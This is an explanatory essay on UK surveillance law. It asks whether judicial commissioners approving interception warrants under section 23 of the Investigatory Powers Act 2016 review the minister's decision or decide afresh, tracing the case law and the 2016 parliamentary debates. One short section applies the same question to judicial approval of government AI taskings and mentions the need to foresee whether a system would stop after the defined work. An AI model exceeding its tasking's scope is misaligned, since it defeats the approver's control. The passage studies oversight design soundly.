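# How far a judge approving state AI actions should defer to the minister: judicial review or a fresh decision on the merits

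## What is a judicial commissioner asked to decide?

In the United Kingdom, a minister who wants to let the police or the intelligence services listen to someone's phone calls or read their messages needs a judge to agree. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the main statute on state surveillance of communications, sets this requirement, which officials call the "double lock". A minister (or, for some powers, a chief police officer) decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then approves or refuses that decision. Except in urgent cases, the warrant can't take effect until a commissioner approves it.

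The judge reviews the minister's conclusion that the state should intercept these calls, rather than deciding the question afresh. He applies the principles of judicial review, under which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether the court would have made it. Members of Parliament, lawyers and the commissioners themselves have disagreed about how much discretion that leaves the minister.

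Their disagreement is also relevant outside surveillance. A judicial commissioner is an existing example of a second-branch approver, meaning a person or body outside the executive that must consent to an executive decision before it takes effect. A legislature that wanted such an approver for high-stakes government uses of AI would have to specify what the approver decides, and would face the same choice Parliament faced in 2016.

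### One warrant through the double lock

In an example from the Home Office's guidance for the agencies, *Interception of communications code of practice (accessible)* (2025), intelligence suggests that a British company is exporting goods in breach of sanctions. Investigators do not know who in the company is responsible, and many of the staff work away from the office, so they want to intercept traffic across the company's whole network. Suppose HMRC, the tax and customs authority, runs the case. It is one of nine British bodies that can apply for an interception warrant, alongside the three intelligence services, defence intelligence, the National Crime Agency and three police forces.

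HMRC's officials write the application. They set out the legal ground, the background to the investigation, the communications they want and what they expect to learn. They have to explain why the intrusion is proportionate, whether something less intrusive would do, and how it would affect the privacy of employees who have done nothing wrong, which the guidance calls "collateral intrusion". More than one official at HMRC should check the case before it is submitted. Under the same code of practice, they must also present the case fairly and make all reasonable efforts to take account of information that weakens it. This last duty matters because the company does not know about the application and nobody argues on its behalf, so the minister and the judge depend heavily on what HMRC chooses to show them.

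The application goes to a Secretary of State, or to the Scottish Ministers in some Scottish cases. To issue the warrant, the minister must consider that it is necessary, that the conduct it authorises is proportionate, and that satisfactory arrangements exist for handling and disclosing the material obtained.

Necessity means that the state needs the measure for a purpose the law allows. For an ordinary interception warrant, the purposes are national security, preventing or detecting serious crime, and the country's economic well-being where that also bears on national security. The sanctions case would probably rest on serious crime. This covers offences for which an adult with no criminal record could be sentenced to three years or more in prison, and crimes involving violence, substantial financial gain or large numbers of people acting together. The minister cannot issue a warrant merely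 to gather evidence for a trial.

Proportionality requires that the aim justify the intrusion and that no less intrusive means would achieve it. The Home Office describes the assessment as balancing the seriousness of the intrusion against the need for the activity, and adds that the activity should have a realistic prospect of bringing the expected benefit.

The papers then go to a commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office. The Prime Minister appoints him, but only on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor, the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the group. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* he serves for three years, and nobody can remove him early without a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except after bankruptcy, a prison sentence or a few similar events.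 According to *Authorisations*, a public page from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), commissioners ask applicants for more information when they feel a case needs it.

If the commissioner approves, the minister tells HMRC, which can then begin. If he refuses, he must give the minister written reasons. Section 23, which governs the approval, does not require him to give reasons for approving.

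If a judicial commissioner refuses to approve a warrant, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide whether to approve it, unless he was the one who refused. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is legally a judicial commissioner too, so the minister gets a second judge who applies the same test and has no wider powers than the first. Since October 2024, a deputy can make that decision when the Investigatory Powers Commissioner is unavailable, but the minister cannot then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide as well. Section 23 gives nobody a way to ask for an approval to be reconsidered.

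If the minister considers the need urgent, she can issue the warrant before a commissioner has approved it. A commissioner must then decide, by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, whether to approve it.

### The wording of section 23

Subsection (1) requires the commissioner to "review the person's conclusions" on whether the warrant is necessary and whether the conduct is proportionate. "The person" is whoever decided to issue the warrant. The word "conclusions" directs the commissioner to the minister's answer, and to the underlying question only through that answer. The subsection does not list the minister's third finding, about the arrangements for handling the material.

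Subsection (2)(a) requires the commissioner to apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" hearing a claim for judicial review. The usual contrast is with merits review, in which the reviewer makes the decision afresh and substitutes his own answer where he disagrees. Deference, which lies between the two, is the weight a reviewer gives to the original decision-maker's judgment because of who made it. A judge may defer to a minister on national security because, unlike him, she has intelligence staff or answers to Parliament.

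"The principles of judicial review" include several tests of varying strictness. Courts examine some decisions more closely than others, and lawyers call the degree of scrutiny the intensity of review. The lightest is the Wednesbury test, under which a decision stands unless no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it. Other tests are stricter, and section 23 does not specify which one a commissioner should use.

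Subsection (2)(b), which Parliament added while the bill was going through, is about care. The commissioner must consider necessity and proportionality with "a sufficient degree of care" to make sure that he complies with the privacy duties in section 2. Those duties apply to any public authority that applies for, issues or approves a warrant. Under section 2 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* each of them must have regard to:

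- whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result;
- whether the information is so sensitive that it calls for a higher level of protection (the examples include lawyers' confidential dealings with clients, journalists' sources, and correspondence between members of Parliament and their constituents);
- the public interest in keeping telecoms networks and the post secure and free from tampering;
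- any other aspect of the public interest in protecting privacy.

These duties are less demanding than they appear. A person can have regard to a factor and still give it little weight. The duties also apply only so far as they are relevant, and must be weighed alongside other considerations, including national security, the fight against serious crime, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the rest of public law.

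But these duties do bind the commissioner personally. He has to consider less intrusive means himself, not just note that the minister did. This is hard to reconcile with subsection (2)(a), because the first item on the list, whether less intrusive means would do, is also half of what proportionality means. Under the Home Office's code of practice, which goes further than the statute, nobody should treat an interference with privacy as proportionate if less intrusive means could reasonably obtain the same information. If a commissioner decides that HMRC could have learned everything it wanted to know from customs declarations, he has more or less made up his own mind on proportionality, and it is not obvious how he can then ask only whether the minister was entitled to her conclusion.

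One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to read (b) as governing how thoroughly the commissioner looks and (a) as governing when he may refuse. That fits the wording, since "care" describes how something is considered and does not settle whose answer prevails. Section 25 gives this reading some support. After a commissioner has refused to approve an urgent warrant and ordered the destruction of what it produced, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review the order, and the section allows him to "make a fresh determination". So Parliament had words for a decision on the merits and used them two sections later. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer is examining another judge's order, not a minister's judgment about national security.

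Section 229 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* removes one possible source of deference. In most of their work, commissioners must not jeopardise an operation or unduly impede the effectiveness of the intelligence services and the police, but these duties do not apply when they decide whether to approve a warrant. Any deference a commissioner owes the minister must therefore come from the principles of judicial review.

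Even the oversight body, IPCO, mixes the two tasks in its own summary. It tells the public that commissioners must review the conclusions that the minister reached, which is the statutory language. In the next sentence, which begins "in other words", it says that commissioners make sure the warrant *is* necessary, and a little further on it says they "need to believe" that it is proportionate. A web page for the general public is weak evidence of how judges decide cases, and the wording may be no more than loose drafting, but it shows how easily a description of reviewing the minister's decision can become a description of making a fresh one.

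### Disagreeing with a decision and letting it stand

In the sanctions case, the commissioner reads the file and thinks that he would have done it differently. He would have intercepted the communications of the export manager and two of her colleagues for a month, and extended the interception to the whole company only if that failed.

On merits review, a judicial commissioner who thinks a narrower warrant would have been enough will find the wider one disproportionate and refuse to approve it.

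On judicial review, the commissioner has more to do before he can refuse. He must consider whether the minister asked the right question, whether she took account of what mattered, including the employees who have nothing to do with the exports, and whether she had material to support her conclusion and could properly reach it. Suppose HMRC addressed the narrower option in its application, explaining that it had no reason to suspect the export manager more than anyone else and that a month's delay might let another shipment go. The minister weighed this and preferred the wider warrant. The commissioner still thinks she was wrong, but sensible people could differ, so he has to approve the warrant, at least under the more deferential versions of the test.

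In a different version of the file, the application never mentions a narrower warrant, although a note in the background section shows that HMRC identified the three people responsible some weeks ago. The commissioner can refuse this badly prepared application on either standard, because the minister missed something she had to consider. The choice of standard decides the outcome when an application is competently argued but the commissioner still thinks it is mistaken.

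### Where else the wording applies

Section 23 covers warrants to intercept communications, to examine the content of messages already collected under a bulk warrant when the person concerned is in the British Islands, and to give help to foreign authorities or seek it from them. Section 108 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* repeats section 23's test for equipment interference, the statutory name for hacking into phones, computers and networks. Chief constables and other heads of law enforcement bodies can issue equipment interference warrants, as ministers can. A commissioner may therefore review a police officer's conclusions under the same wording that applies to a Secretary of State's, even though one common reason for deferring to a minister, that she answers to Parliament, does not apply to a police officer.

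The bulk powers let the intelligence services collect material on a large scale and search it afterwards. The commissioner's review follows the same pattern for these powers but covers an additional question. For bulk equipment interference, section 179 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the commissioner to review the Secretary of State's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, and on the purposes for which analysts will examine the material collected. Some measures other than warrants also need approval. According to IPCO's *Useful Definitions*, a minister needs a commissioner's agreement before issuing a technical capability notice, which obliges a telecommunications or postal company to make sure it can help with surveillance.

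Parliament amended the statute in 2024 to create new regimes for bulk personal datasets, allow for deputy commissioners, and let other ministers stand in for the Prime Minister in giving the additional approval that a warrant against a member of Parliament needs. It did not change section 23, which has the same wording in the consolidated version of January 2026 as when it was enacted. Section 2 changed only in the range of decisions it covers, and its four considerations are the same as in 2016.

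### The same question for an AI system

Very little in section 23 is specific to surveillance. Parliament could require a judge's approval before an AI tasking, meaning a state body's instruction to an AI system to carry out a defined piece of work with real-world effects. For example, a department might want a system to trace the accounts behind a sanctions-busting network and freeze them as it finds them. If the new law copied section 23, the judge would review the minister's conclusions that the tasking was necessary and proportionate. The judge would not be expressly required to consider whether the system would do the work described and then stop, but could perhaps do so as part of proportionality.

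The Home Office's code of practice contains a partial form of such a requirement for warrants that cover groups or whole investigations. The minister must be able to foresee the interference well enough to assess it properly, and should not issue the warrant if she can't. For an interception warrant, she mostly needs to know whose communications the agency will collect, but for an AI tasking she would also need to predict what the system will do once it starts.

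So whoever drafts the rule has to decide which of the minister's findings the approver should examine. For each one, the drafter also has to decide whether the approver should ask if the minister was entitled to reach it, or if he would have reached it himself.

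## How much deference do the principles of judicial review require?

Courts choose which test of judicial review to apply by looking at what a decision does and who made it. A judge reviewing a council's parking scheme will step in only if the scheme is unlawful or absurd, but will look much harder at an order that confines someone to his home. Surveillance warrants are hard to place because they interfere with privacy, which judges protect closely, but ministers often issue them for national security, on which judges tend to trust ministers.

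### From unreasonable to disproportionate

The Wednesbury test takes its name from an English town whose council let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept children out. The cinema's owners challenged the condition in 1947 and lost, because a reasonable council could have imposed it.

In 1984, in a case about trade unions at the intelligence agency GCHQ, Lord Diplock renamed Wednesbury unreasonableness "irrationality" and listed two other grounds for overturning a decision: illegality, where the minister gets the law wrong, and procedural impropriety, where she reaches the decision unfairly. Forsyth, a Cambridge law professor who gave evidence to Parliament on the draft of the 2016 Act, explains that most decisions have a range of lawful outcomes, and the minister may pick whichever she thinks best. She answers to Parliament for that choice. The judge has the final say only if the challenger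 establishes one of the three grounds.

Fairness, one of the grounds of judicial review, normally requires hearing the person affected. Judges can't apply that requirement to warrants, because a suspect can't be warned that the state is about to listen to his calls. Forsyth thought judges might compensate by reviewing more intensively on the other grounds.

Even the Wednesbury test is stricter than its wording suggests, because judges can apply it to the reasoning as well as the result. Cornerstone Barristers' *Resurgence of rationaility* (2025), a set of slides for lawyers, gives the example of a chief constable who decided to march with Pride. The court worked out what a rational decision-maker would have considered before deciding, and found that she had not analysed whether marching might interfere with her officers' duty to act impartially. Her reasoning therefore gave no rational basis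 for the decision. A commissioner who applied only this test could refuse a warrant with a similar gap in its reasoning, although the minister could then supply the missing analysis and resubmit the same warrant.

Judges have asked for more than this when a decision interferes with important rights, even without human rights legislation. In Pham, a 2015 citizenship case, Lord Reed inferred from earlier rulings that courts may read a statute as permitting only as much interference as is "objectively established to be necessary". He said this was in substance a requirement of proportionality.

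The Human Rights Act 1998 made proportionality routine. It forbids public authorities to act incompatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to respect for private life and correspondence in article 8. In *Bank Mellat (No 2)*, decided in 2013, the Supreme Court set out four questions for judging whether an interference is proportionate. It repeated them in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on Russia:

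1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

The Treasury barred Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from doing business in London to stop money reaching Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Ministers told Parliament that the bank's internal procedures were at fault, but in court they relied instead on a risk that affected Iranian banks in general. They could not explain why ordinary financial sanctions and risk warnings were enough for the other banks but not for Bank Mellat, and they lost the case.

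A decision can pass the Wednesbury test and still fail on these questions. The UK Supreme Court said in Shvidler that even if a decision-maker considers everything relevant and reaches a rational conclusion, a court may still find that the measure fails to strike a fair balance.

### Who decides whether a warrant is proportionate?

Tom Hickman, a public-law barrister, argued to the parliamentary committee examining the draft bill that a commissioner would therefore decide proportionality for himself. *The Investigatory Powers Bill*, a March 2016 blog post by Karemba, sets out Hickman's argument and the replies to it.

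Hickman noted that interception always engages the right to privacy. He regarded it as settled law that, in human rights cases, courts decide for themselves whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. A court would therefore apply this principle on judicial review, and a statute that requires commissioners to apply judicial review principles requires them to do the same, rather than confining them to the Wednesbury test. He thought the reference to judicial review was unfortunate because it was unclear, but that it should make no difference in substance.

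He relied on *Belfast City Council v Miss Behavin' Ltd*, a 2007 House of Lords case about a licence for a sex shop. Lord Hoffmann held that the court had to decide whether the council had violated the company's rights, not whether the councillors had properly considered them.

This helps ministers as well as their opponents. A minister can lose despite weighing privacy carefully if the warrant is disproportionate, and can win without having considered privacy if it is proportionate. But Lord Mance added in the same case that if the decision-maker has not considered the right, the judge has no considered opinion to rely on and must look more closely himself. A commissioner could also refuse the warrant on ordinary public-law grounds if the minister ignored privacy, because she had to consider it.

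Martin Chamberlain, another barrister, told the committee that even in fundamental rights cases there is "a spectrum in terms of intensity of review". Some judges review very lightly and others very strictly, and nothing in the bill guaranteed that commissioners would review strictly. Chamberlain's point is compatible with Hickman's, because a judge can decide proportionality for himself and still give the minister's opinion so much weight that he almost never disagrees with her.

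Matthew Ryder, also a barrister, said that in judicial review the judge is essentially bound by the Secretary of State's assessment of the facts and applies the legal principles to it. If he is right, Hickman's commissioner would judge proportionality for himself, but on the minister's version of events. That would make the review much weaker, because a commissioner who accepts that a man is in regular contact with a bomb-maker will find almost any interception of the man's phone proportionate.

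Karemba quotes a Court of Appeal judgment that supports less deference. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v MB* concerned control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects. To make an order, the minister needed reasonable grounds for suspecting involvement in terrorism. The judges held that a reviewing court must decide for itself whether those grounds exist, and said they could not see how else it could review the decision.

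Karemba doubts that MB applies to surveillance. Control orders came close to taking away liberty, which the Convention protects more strictly than privacy, and Lord Sumption had said in a speech that courts reliably apply intensive scrutiny in cases about detention. This difference between the rights is a good reason to expect lighter review of warrants overall, but the reasoning in MB does not depend on liberty. Whichever right is at stake, a judge cannot check whether facts meet a legal threshold without deciding what the threshold requires. However, the passage in MB is about suspicion and leaves open who decides whether a restriction is necessary. It also does not stop a judge from taking the underlying facts from the minister's file, so MB is only a partial answer to Ryder's point.

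### Why judges defer on national security

The modern case for deference comes mainly from Lord Hoffmann's speech in *Rehman*, a deportation case decided by the House of Lords in 2001. He argued that ministers, unlike judges, answer to the public for protecting national security, and that they have expert advisers and secret information that a court lacks. Later judges have repeated both reasons.

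The second reason does not apply to every question. For example, a minister has no special expertise in judging how much a search distresses a family.

The Supreme Court applied his approach to free speech in *Lord Carlile* in 2014. Members of both Houses of Parliament had invited a dissident Iranian politician to an event at Westminster, and the Home Secretary refused to let her into the country because the Iranian government or its supporters might retaliate. The majority upheld the refusal. Lord Sumption held that the court must test whether the factual basis for a decision is robust enough to support the interference with rights. But he wrote that "no review, however intense, can entitle the court to substitute its own decision". The judges had no experience or material that would justify preferring their own prediction of Iran's reaction over the Foreign Office's.

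Lord Kerr dissented. He thought that because Iran's reaction was so hard to predict, the government's prediction was unreliable and deserved much less weight. Lord Sumption agreed that the prediction was uncertain but held that precautions against threats always rest on uncertain predictions. That does not fully answer Lord Kerr's argument. Secret information and long experience are good reasons to trust a forecast if they make it more accurate, and a court that cannot tell whether they do is deferring to the forecaster's status. But a judge who rejects the official forecast must replace it with another, and his own is unlikely to be better.

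In 2021 the Supreme Court returned to Lord Hoffmann's speech in Shamima Begum's case. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), she left Britain for Syria at 15 and married an ISIL fighter. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship in 2019 on the ground that her return would be a risk to national security. Appeals of this kind go to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear secret evidence. The Supreme Court held that SIAC should review the minister's assessment on public-law principles. Policy Exchange, a think tank that welcomed the ruling, notes that the court built mainly on what Lord Hoffmann had said about institutional competence and democratic legitimacy.

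Even Begum does not require deference on every question. According to a passage in the judgment, a court decides for itself whether someone's Convention rights have been violated. The Supreme Court later cited that passage in support of Hickman's side of the argument.

Ministers do not always win when they cite national security. In the Belmarsh case of 2004, the House of Lords ruled against a law that allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, but not British ones. The government evidently thought that ordinary police and security measures were enough for British suspects who posed the same threat, and could not explain why they were not enough for foreigners. Bank Mellat won on a similar argument. In both cases the judges found the government's position inconsistent, which they could do without predicting what terrorists or the Iranian government would do.

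Forsyth expected commissioners to show considerable deference on national security and the country's economic well-being. He admitted that the limits of the minister's freedom were ill-defined, and he wanted Parliament to define them more clearly than a bare reference to judicial review could.

### What the 2025 rulings changed

Two Supreme Court decisions in 2025 made the boundaries somewhat clearer. The UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) concerned a British mother of three who had lived in ISIL territory in Syria. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship on national security grounds and later refused to let her enter Britain to rejoin her children. Her lawyers argued that SIAC should make its own findings on the "building blocks" of the minister's assessment, such as whether she had aligned herself with ISIL, and send the case back to the minister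 if those findings made a different assessment possible.

All five judges rejected this. The court's official summary, *U3 (AP) (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2025), explains why. A risk is a possibility, and several pieces of intelligence that prove little on their own can together give good reason to fear a risk. SIAC can make findings of fact on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), but it cannot settle every question about risk that way. It should ask whether the evidence as a whole gave the minister a rational basis for her assessment. The Court of Appeal was wrong to ask instead whether facts established on the balance of probabilities supported it. The minister could have a rational basis even if the chance that U3 had been in Syria at all was below 50%.

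This matters for commissioners because SIAC has much greater powers than they do. It hears both sides, considers evidence that emerged after the decision, and finds facts. If SIAC may not replace the minister's assessment of risk with its own, a commissioner who reads only one side's file has a weak claim to do so. Within two months, High Court judges hearing challenges to arms exports and to the ban on the protest group Palestine Action had relied on what the UK Supreme Court said about giving weight to ministers.

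Shvidler is closer to section 23 because the sanctions statute uses nearly the same words. Someone under British sanctions can ask the High Court to set aside the minister's decision, and the court must apply "the principles applicable on an application for judicial review". Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, had all his assets frozen worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government's grounds were that he was an associate of Roman Abramovich, a Russian billionaire with ties to President Putin, and had been a director of Evraz, a mining company with operations in Russia.

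The High Court judge rejected the argument that a less drastic measure would have been enough. He wrote that he could properly say only that the government's analysis was "not self-evidently irrational or outside the range of reasonable responses". The Court of Appeal held that he had asked the wrong question by relying on this kind of reasoning, and the UK Supreme Court agreed with its statement of the law. The majority, citing Miss Behavin', held that a court must assess proportionality for itself.

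Hickman made the same argument nine years earlier, and the sanctions statute refers to judicial review much as section 23 does. It now seems very hard to argue that those words alone limit a commissioner to the Wednesbury test when privacy is at stake. The government could still point out that section 23 requires a commissioner to "review the person's conclusions", whereas the sanctions court reviews a decision. That difference could support a narrower role, but it would be odd if it allowed a commissioner to approve a warrant that a court would have to find disproportionate.

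But the majority also adopted much of what Chamberlain had said. They described a "spectrum" between making a decision and reviewing one, and they gave ministers a wide margin on all four of the Bank Mellat questions, so far as the answers depend on national security or foreign policy. Lord Sumption had written in Lord Carlile that a court is entitled to give special weight to a decision-maker with special competence, and the majority added that a court is required to do so.

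The majority left one question to the judges, how a measure affects the person it targets, because ministers are no better placed than a court to assess it. They therefore assessed for themselves what the freeze had done to Shvidler and his family. They accepted that the freeze was drastic but still found it proportionate, and the court dismissed his appeal by four votes to one.

Lord Leggatt, who dissented, accepted the four-part test but criticised the wording of its last question. He thought "fair balance" misleading because benefits to society and a wrong done to one person cannot be measured on a common scale, and he preferred to ask whether the interference is just. He also thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's opinion that it has struck a fair balance. A minister is a party to the dispute and is supposed to promote the collective interest, so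 he considered her badly placed to judge whether that interest should override one person's rights.

He also examined the government's predictions more closely. An official had said that freezing Shvidler's assets would deter others from doing business with people close to Putin, and would encourage Shvidler to put pressure on Abramovich. Lord Leggatt accepted that courts should give weight to expertise, but he could find no evidence or accumulated experience behind these claims and called them "armchair theories". Abramovich's own assets were already frozen, and it was not obvious why freezing a friend's assets would influence him. The majority thought a person might act to help a friend even if he would not do so to protect his own interests.

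Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) presents the dissent as showing a sharp division over the role of judges in proportionality cases. Five judges applied the same four-part test to the same evidence, and one reached the opposite answer because he gave less weight to an official's forecast. The narrower but more useful lesson for commissioners is that a statute could adopt the strictest-sounding test and still leave the outcome to depend mostly on how much weight the approver gives such forecasts.

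### Law, facts, predictions and the final balance

A warrant application contains claims about what the law allows, what has happened, what will happen, and whether the intrusion is justified. Courts defer to the minister to different degrees on each.

A judge owes the minister no deference on questions of law. If the minister thinks "serious crime" covers a minor tax offence and the statute excludes it, the judge refuses the warrant, however experienced the minister's advisers are. The judge also refuses if the minister treats a measure as necessary merely because it would be useful.

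Primary facts are things that have already happened or are true now, such as who owns a phone or whether two people met. Ryder is broadly right about them in the ordinary case. A judge on judicial review does not usually hear witnesses or make his own findings, so he starts from the minister's account, but he can still reject an account that nobody could reasonably draw from the evidence. Under Lord Carlile he must also ask whether the evidence is robust enough to justify the intrusion, and under MB he decides for himself whether it meets a legal threshold such as reasonable suspicion. The effect on people whose privacy is at stake is also partly a matter of fact, and after Shvidler a judge has no reason to defer on it.

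At least in national security cases, judges defer most to predictions, such as that a suspect will flee if he learns of the investigation, or that listening to his calls will reveal who is paying him. In the companion case to Shvidler, the government had detained a Russian's yacht in London to put pressure on the Kremlin. The majority thought it plausible that this would help, and held that judges were wholly unqualified to substitute their own view. Under Lord Leggatt's approach, a judge would give a forecast more weight when officials show what it rests on than when they merely assert it. That seems the better approach for a commissioner, since he can ask the agency how often similar forecasts have come true. It is also compatible with the majority's ruling if he uses the answer to weigh the agency's forecast and does not make a rival one.

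In the final balance, the court itself judges whether the expected benefit justifies the intrusion, but it respects the minister's view of how much the public interest matters. It gives that view less respect where the minister never considered the point or where the right is especially important. In Shvidler, the majority and Lord Leggatt disagreed most openly about this final balance.

An application rarely separates observations neatly from inferences. The statement "She is probably the courier" combines observations, such as a visit to a particular flat, with an inference an analyst drew from them. After U3, a judge cannot insist that the agency prove the inference on the balance of probabilities, but can ask which observations it rests on and check them against the file.

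### One application under three standards

Suppose MI5, the domestic intelligence service, asks the Home Secretary for a warrant covering all fourteen members of a university engineering group. A source has reported that one of them is passing drone-guidance designs to a foreign state. The source has been right several times and wrong twice. University records, which MI5 already holds, show that only four of the fourteen have opened the designs. MI5 wants to cover the whole group because the culprit might have used a colleague's login, although it has no evidence that anyone did.

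The Home Secretary considers a warrant for the four and rejects it for that reason. She finds the wider warrant necessary for national security and proportionate, and the papers go to a commissioner.

Under the Wednesbury test, the commissioner approves the minister's decision. She asked the right questions, considered the narrower option and had a reason for rejecting it. People do borrow each other's logins, and a reasonable Home Secretary could decide not to take that risk. The commissioner may think that ten people are about to lose their privacy for very little benefit, but that does not make the minister's decision irrational.

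A commissioner who applies strict proportionality, with little deference, goes through the Bank Mellat questions himself. The aim is plainly important enough, and intercepting the group's communications could help identify the culprit. But he refuses the warrant because MI5 could use less intrusive means. It could start with the four people who opened the designs and apply for the others if that led nowhere. Nothing in the application suggests that more designs are about to leave the country, so a few weeks' delay would not seriously compromise the investigation. He would approve a warrant for only the four, because each of them had access, the source is credible enough and the possible harm is grave.

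On merits review the commissioner takes the decision as if he were the Home Secretary. He agrees that a warrant for the four would be proportionate, but he would not issue one yet. Because the source has been wrong twice, he would give MI5 a fortnight to find a second one. He also worries that universities will stop sharing records if they learn that MI5 used them to monitor staff. So he refuses the warrant for fourteen and would also refuse one for four.

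| Standard | Warrant for all fourteen | Warrant for the four who opened the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesbury | approve | approve |
| Strict proportionality | refuse | approve |
| Merits review | refuse | refuse for now |

The warrant for four shows why proportionality review, even when strict, is different from merits review. Proportionality limits how far the state may go, but the minister may choose any course of action within that limit. On merits review, the judge makes that choice too, and may refuse a lawful warrant because he prefers another plan. Forsyth thought it inappropriate for a commissioner to make that choice when it involves high policy. His example was a warrant to intercept a foreign diplomat's communications, where the minister has to weigh the value of the intelligence against the damage to relations with the other country.

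The law after Shvidler is probably closest to a fourth standard, proportionality with a wide margin for the minister on national security. The commissioner would ask the same four questions, but whether someone borrowed a login, and how much harm a delay would do, are partly matters MI5 knows more about than he does. If the application explained that this foreign state trains its agents to use colleagues' accounts, he would probably approve the warrant for all fourteen.

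As the application stands, MI5 has said only that it might have happened. A commissioner who followed the majority could accept that as a plausible assessment by experienced officials. One who took Lord Leggatt's view would ask what the assessment was based on, and would refuse the warrant if nobody could explain.

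## Why did Parliament choose review over a fresh decision?

Parliament could have settled in 2016 how much a commissioner should defer to the minister. MPs and peers proposed several amendments that would have made the commissioner decide necessity and proportionality for himself. The government resisted all of them because ministers wanted the decision to stay with someone who answers to Parliament. It also helped ministers that people who disagreed about how closely a judge should examine a warrant could all accept the phrase "judicial review", because each understood it differently.

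### Three reviews and a draft bill

Before the 2016 Act, ministers authorised interception without a judge. Lord Murphy, who had signed warrants as a Secretary of State, told the House of Lords in July 2016 that the security services gave him a great deal of information and the decision was then entirely his (Parallel Parliament, *Investigatory Powers Bill Debate*, 2016).

Three reviews in 2015 considered whether to change this. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, wanted ministers to keep the decision. The other two reviews came from a panel at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, and from David Anderson, the barrister who reviewed terrorism laws for the government. Both recommended a double lock for some warrants and a judge alone for others.

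Anderson told the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016) that he had recommended a double lock for warrants that touched on foreign policy or defence. But about 70% of the roughly 2,300 warrants the Home Secretary authorised each year were for the police, and he thought those could go straight to a judicial commissioner. The problem of deference would then have arisen in only a minority of cases, because in the rest there would have been no minister's decision to defer to.

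The government chose a double lock for all of them. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, published the draft bill on 4 November 2015, and Labour's shadow Home Secretary, Andy Burnham, praised its "much stronger safeguards". The draft already required commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review.

Lord Pannick, a barrister who sits in the Lords without a party, raised the problem the same day. Ministers were saying that no warrant would take effect without a judge's approval, but he understood judicial review to be about reasonableness and proper procedure. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill Debate* (2015) records that he asked whether a judge could "countermand" the Secretary of State if the judge considered the warrant unnecessary or disproportionate. Lord Bates, for the government, replied that without the approval of both the minister and the judge "it simply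 cannot happen".

Lord Pannick wanted to know whether a judge could stop a warrant simply because the judge thought it unnecessary. He was told that a judge could stop a warrant, which nobody doubted, but on his actual question Lord Bates said only that more detail would follow.

Burnham soon had doubts as well. In a letter that the New Statesman reported, he wrote that if Labour had understood the draft bill correctly, the party would seek to amend it to ensure a genuine "double lock".

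### Can ministers answer to Parliament for a secret warrant?

Some of the joint committee's witnesses wanted no judge involved. Lord Carlile, one of the parliamentarians who had lost the 2014 case about the Iranian dissident, argued that ministers answer to select committees, to Parliament and ultimately to voters, and that a prime minister can move a bad minister at short notice. Judges are unelected and rarely removed. Owen Paterson, a Conservative MP, said that judges are skilled at interpreting the law, but a warrant is an operational decision for an elected minister.

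The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that no Secretary of State had ever explained a decision on a warrant to Parliament. It is hard to see how one could, because the law forbids people to disclose that a warrant exists, and MPs can't question a minister about a decision they don't know about.

Ministers do answer for the system as a whole. Charles Clarke, who was Home Secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, told the MPs examining the bill in committee that his personal oversight had been very important when he explained to the Commons what the police and the security services were doing. He said it had also led him to deal directly with the people in the services (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2016). This accountability is real, and a minister who had never handled warrants would probably be worse at it, but it doesn't show whether a particular warrant was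 justified.

A bigger problem with using accountability to defend a deferential judge is that it is a reason for a minister to decide, but a much weaker reason for the judge to defer to her afterwards. Under either standard, no warrant takes effect unless a minister wanted it, so the standards differ only when the judge would refuse. If he refuses and an attack follows, the public will probably blame the minister for something she tried to prevent. That is unfair to her, but it can also happen under judicial review, whenever the judge finds a legal flaw, and a fresh decision would only make it more common.

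Peter Gill, another of the joint committee's witnesses, welcomed the draft bill because it added a judge to what had been a minister's political decision. Whether an application passes the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, he wrote, "is, finally, a legal question". On that view, a judge who answers the question for himself isn't taking over the minister's job. Gill's argument is strongest on whether the facts meet the legal test and weakest on predictions, where judges have the least to offer, as the Supreme Court has since confirmed.

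Lord Blunkett, another former Home Secretary, accepted a double lock for a more practical reason. He thought it would be very difficult to withdraw the offer of a judge because so many people were now suspicious of the state. John Reid, who followed Clarke as Home Secretary, told the bill committee that the judge's role was a compromise. He attributed it to Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, general distrust of politicians, and the coalition government of the time.

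### What the joint committee accepted

The joint committee accepted that a judge should be involved, but it still had to decide whether judicial review was the right test. More than thirty organisations and individuals had raised concerns about it. Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, assumed that commissioners would use the Wednesbury test. It called this "an extraordinarily low threshold" for the minister to meet, and thought a judge would hardly ever overturn her decision.

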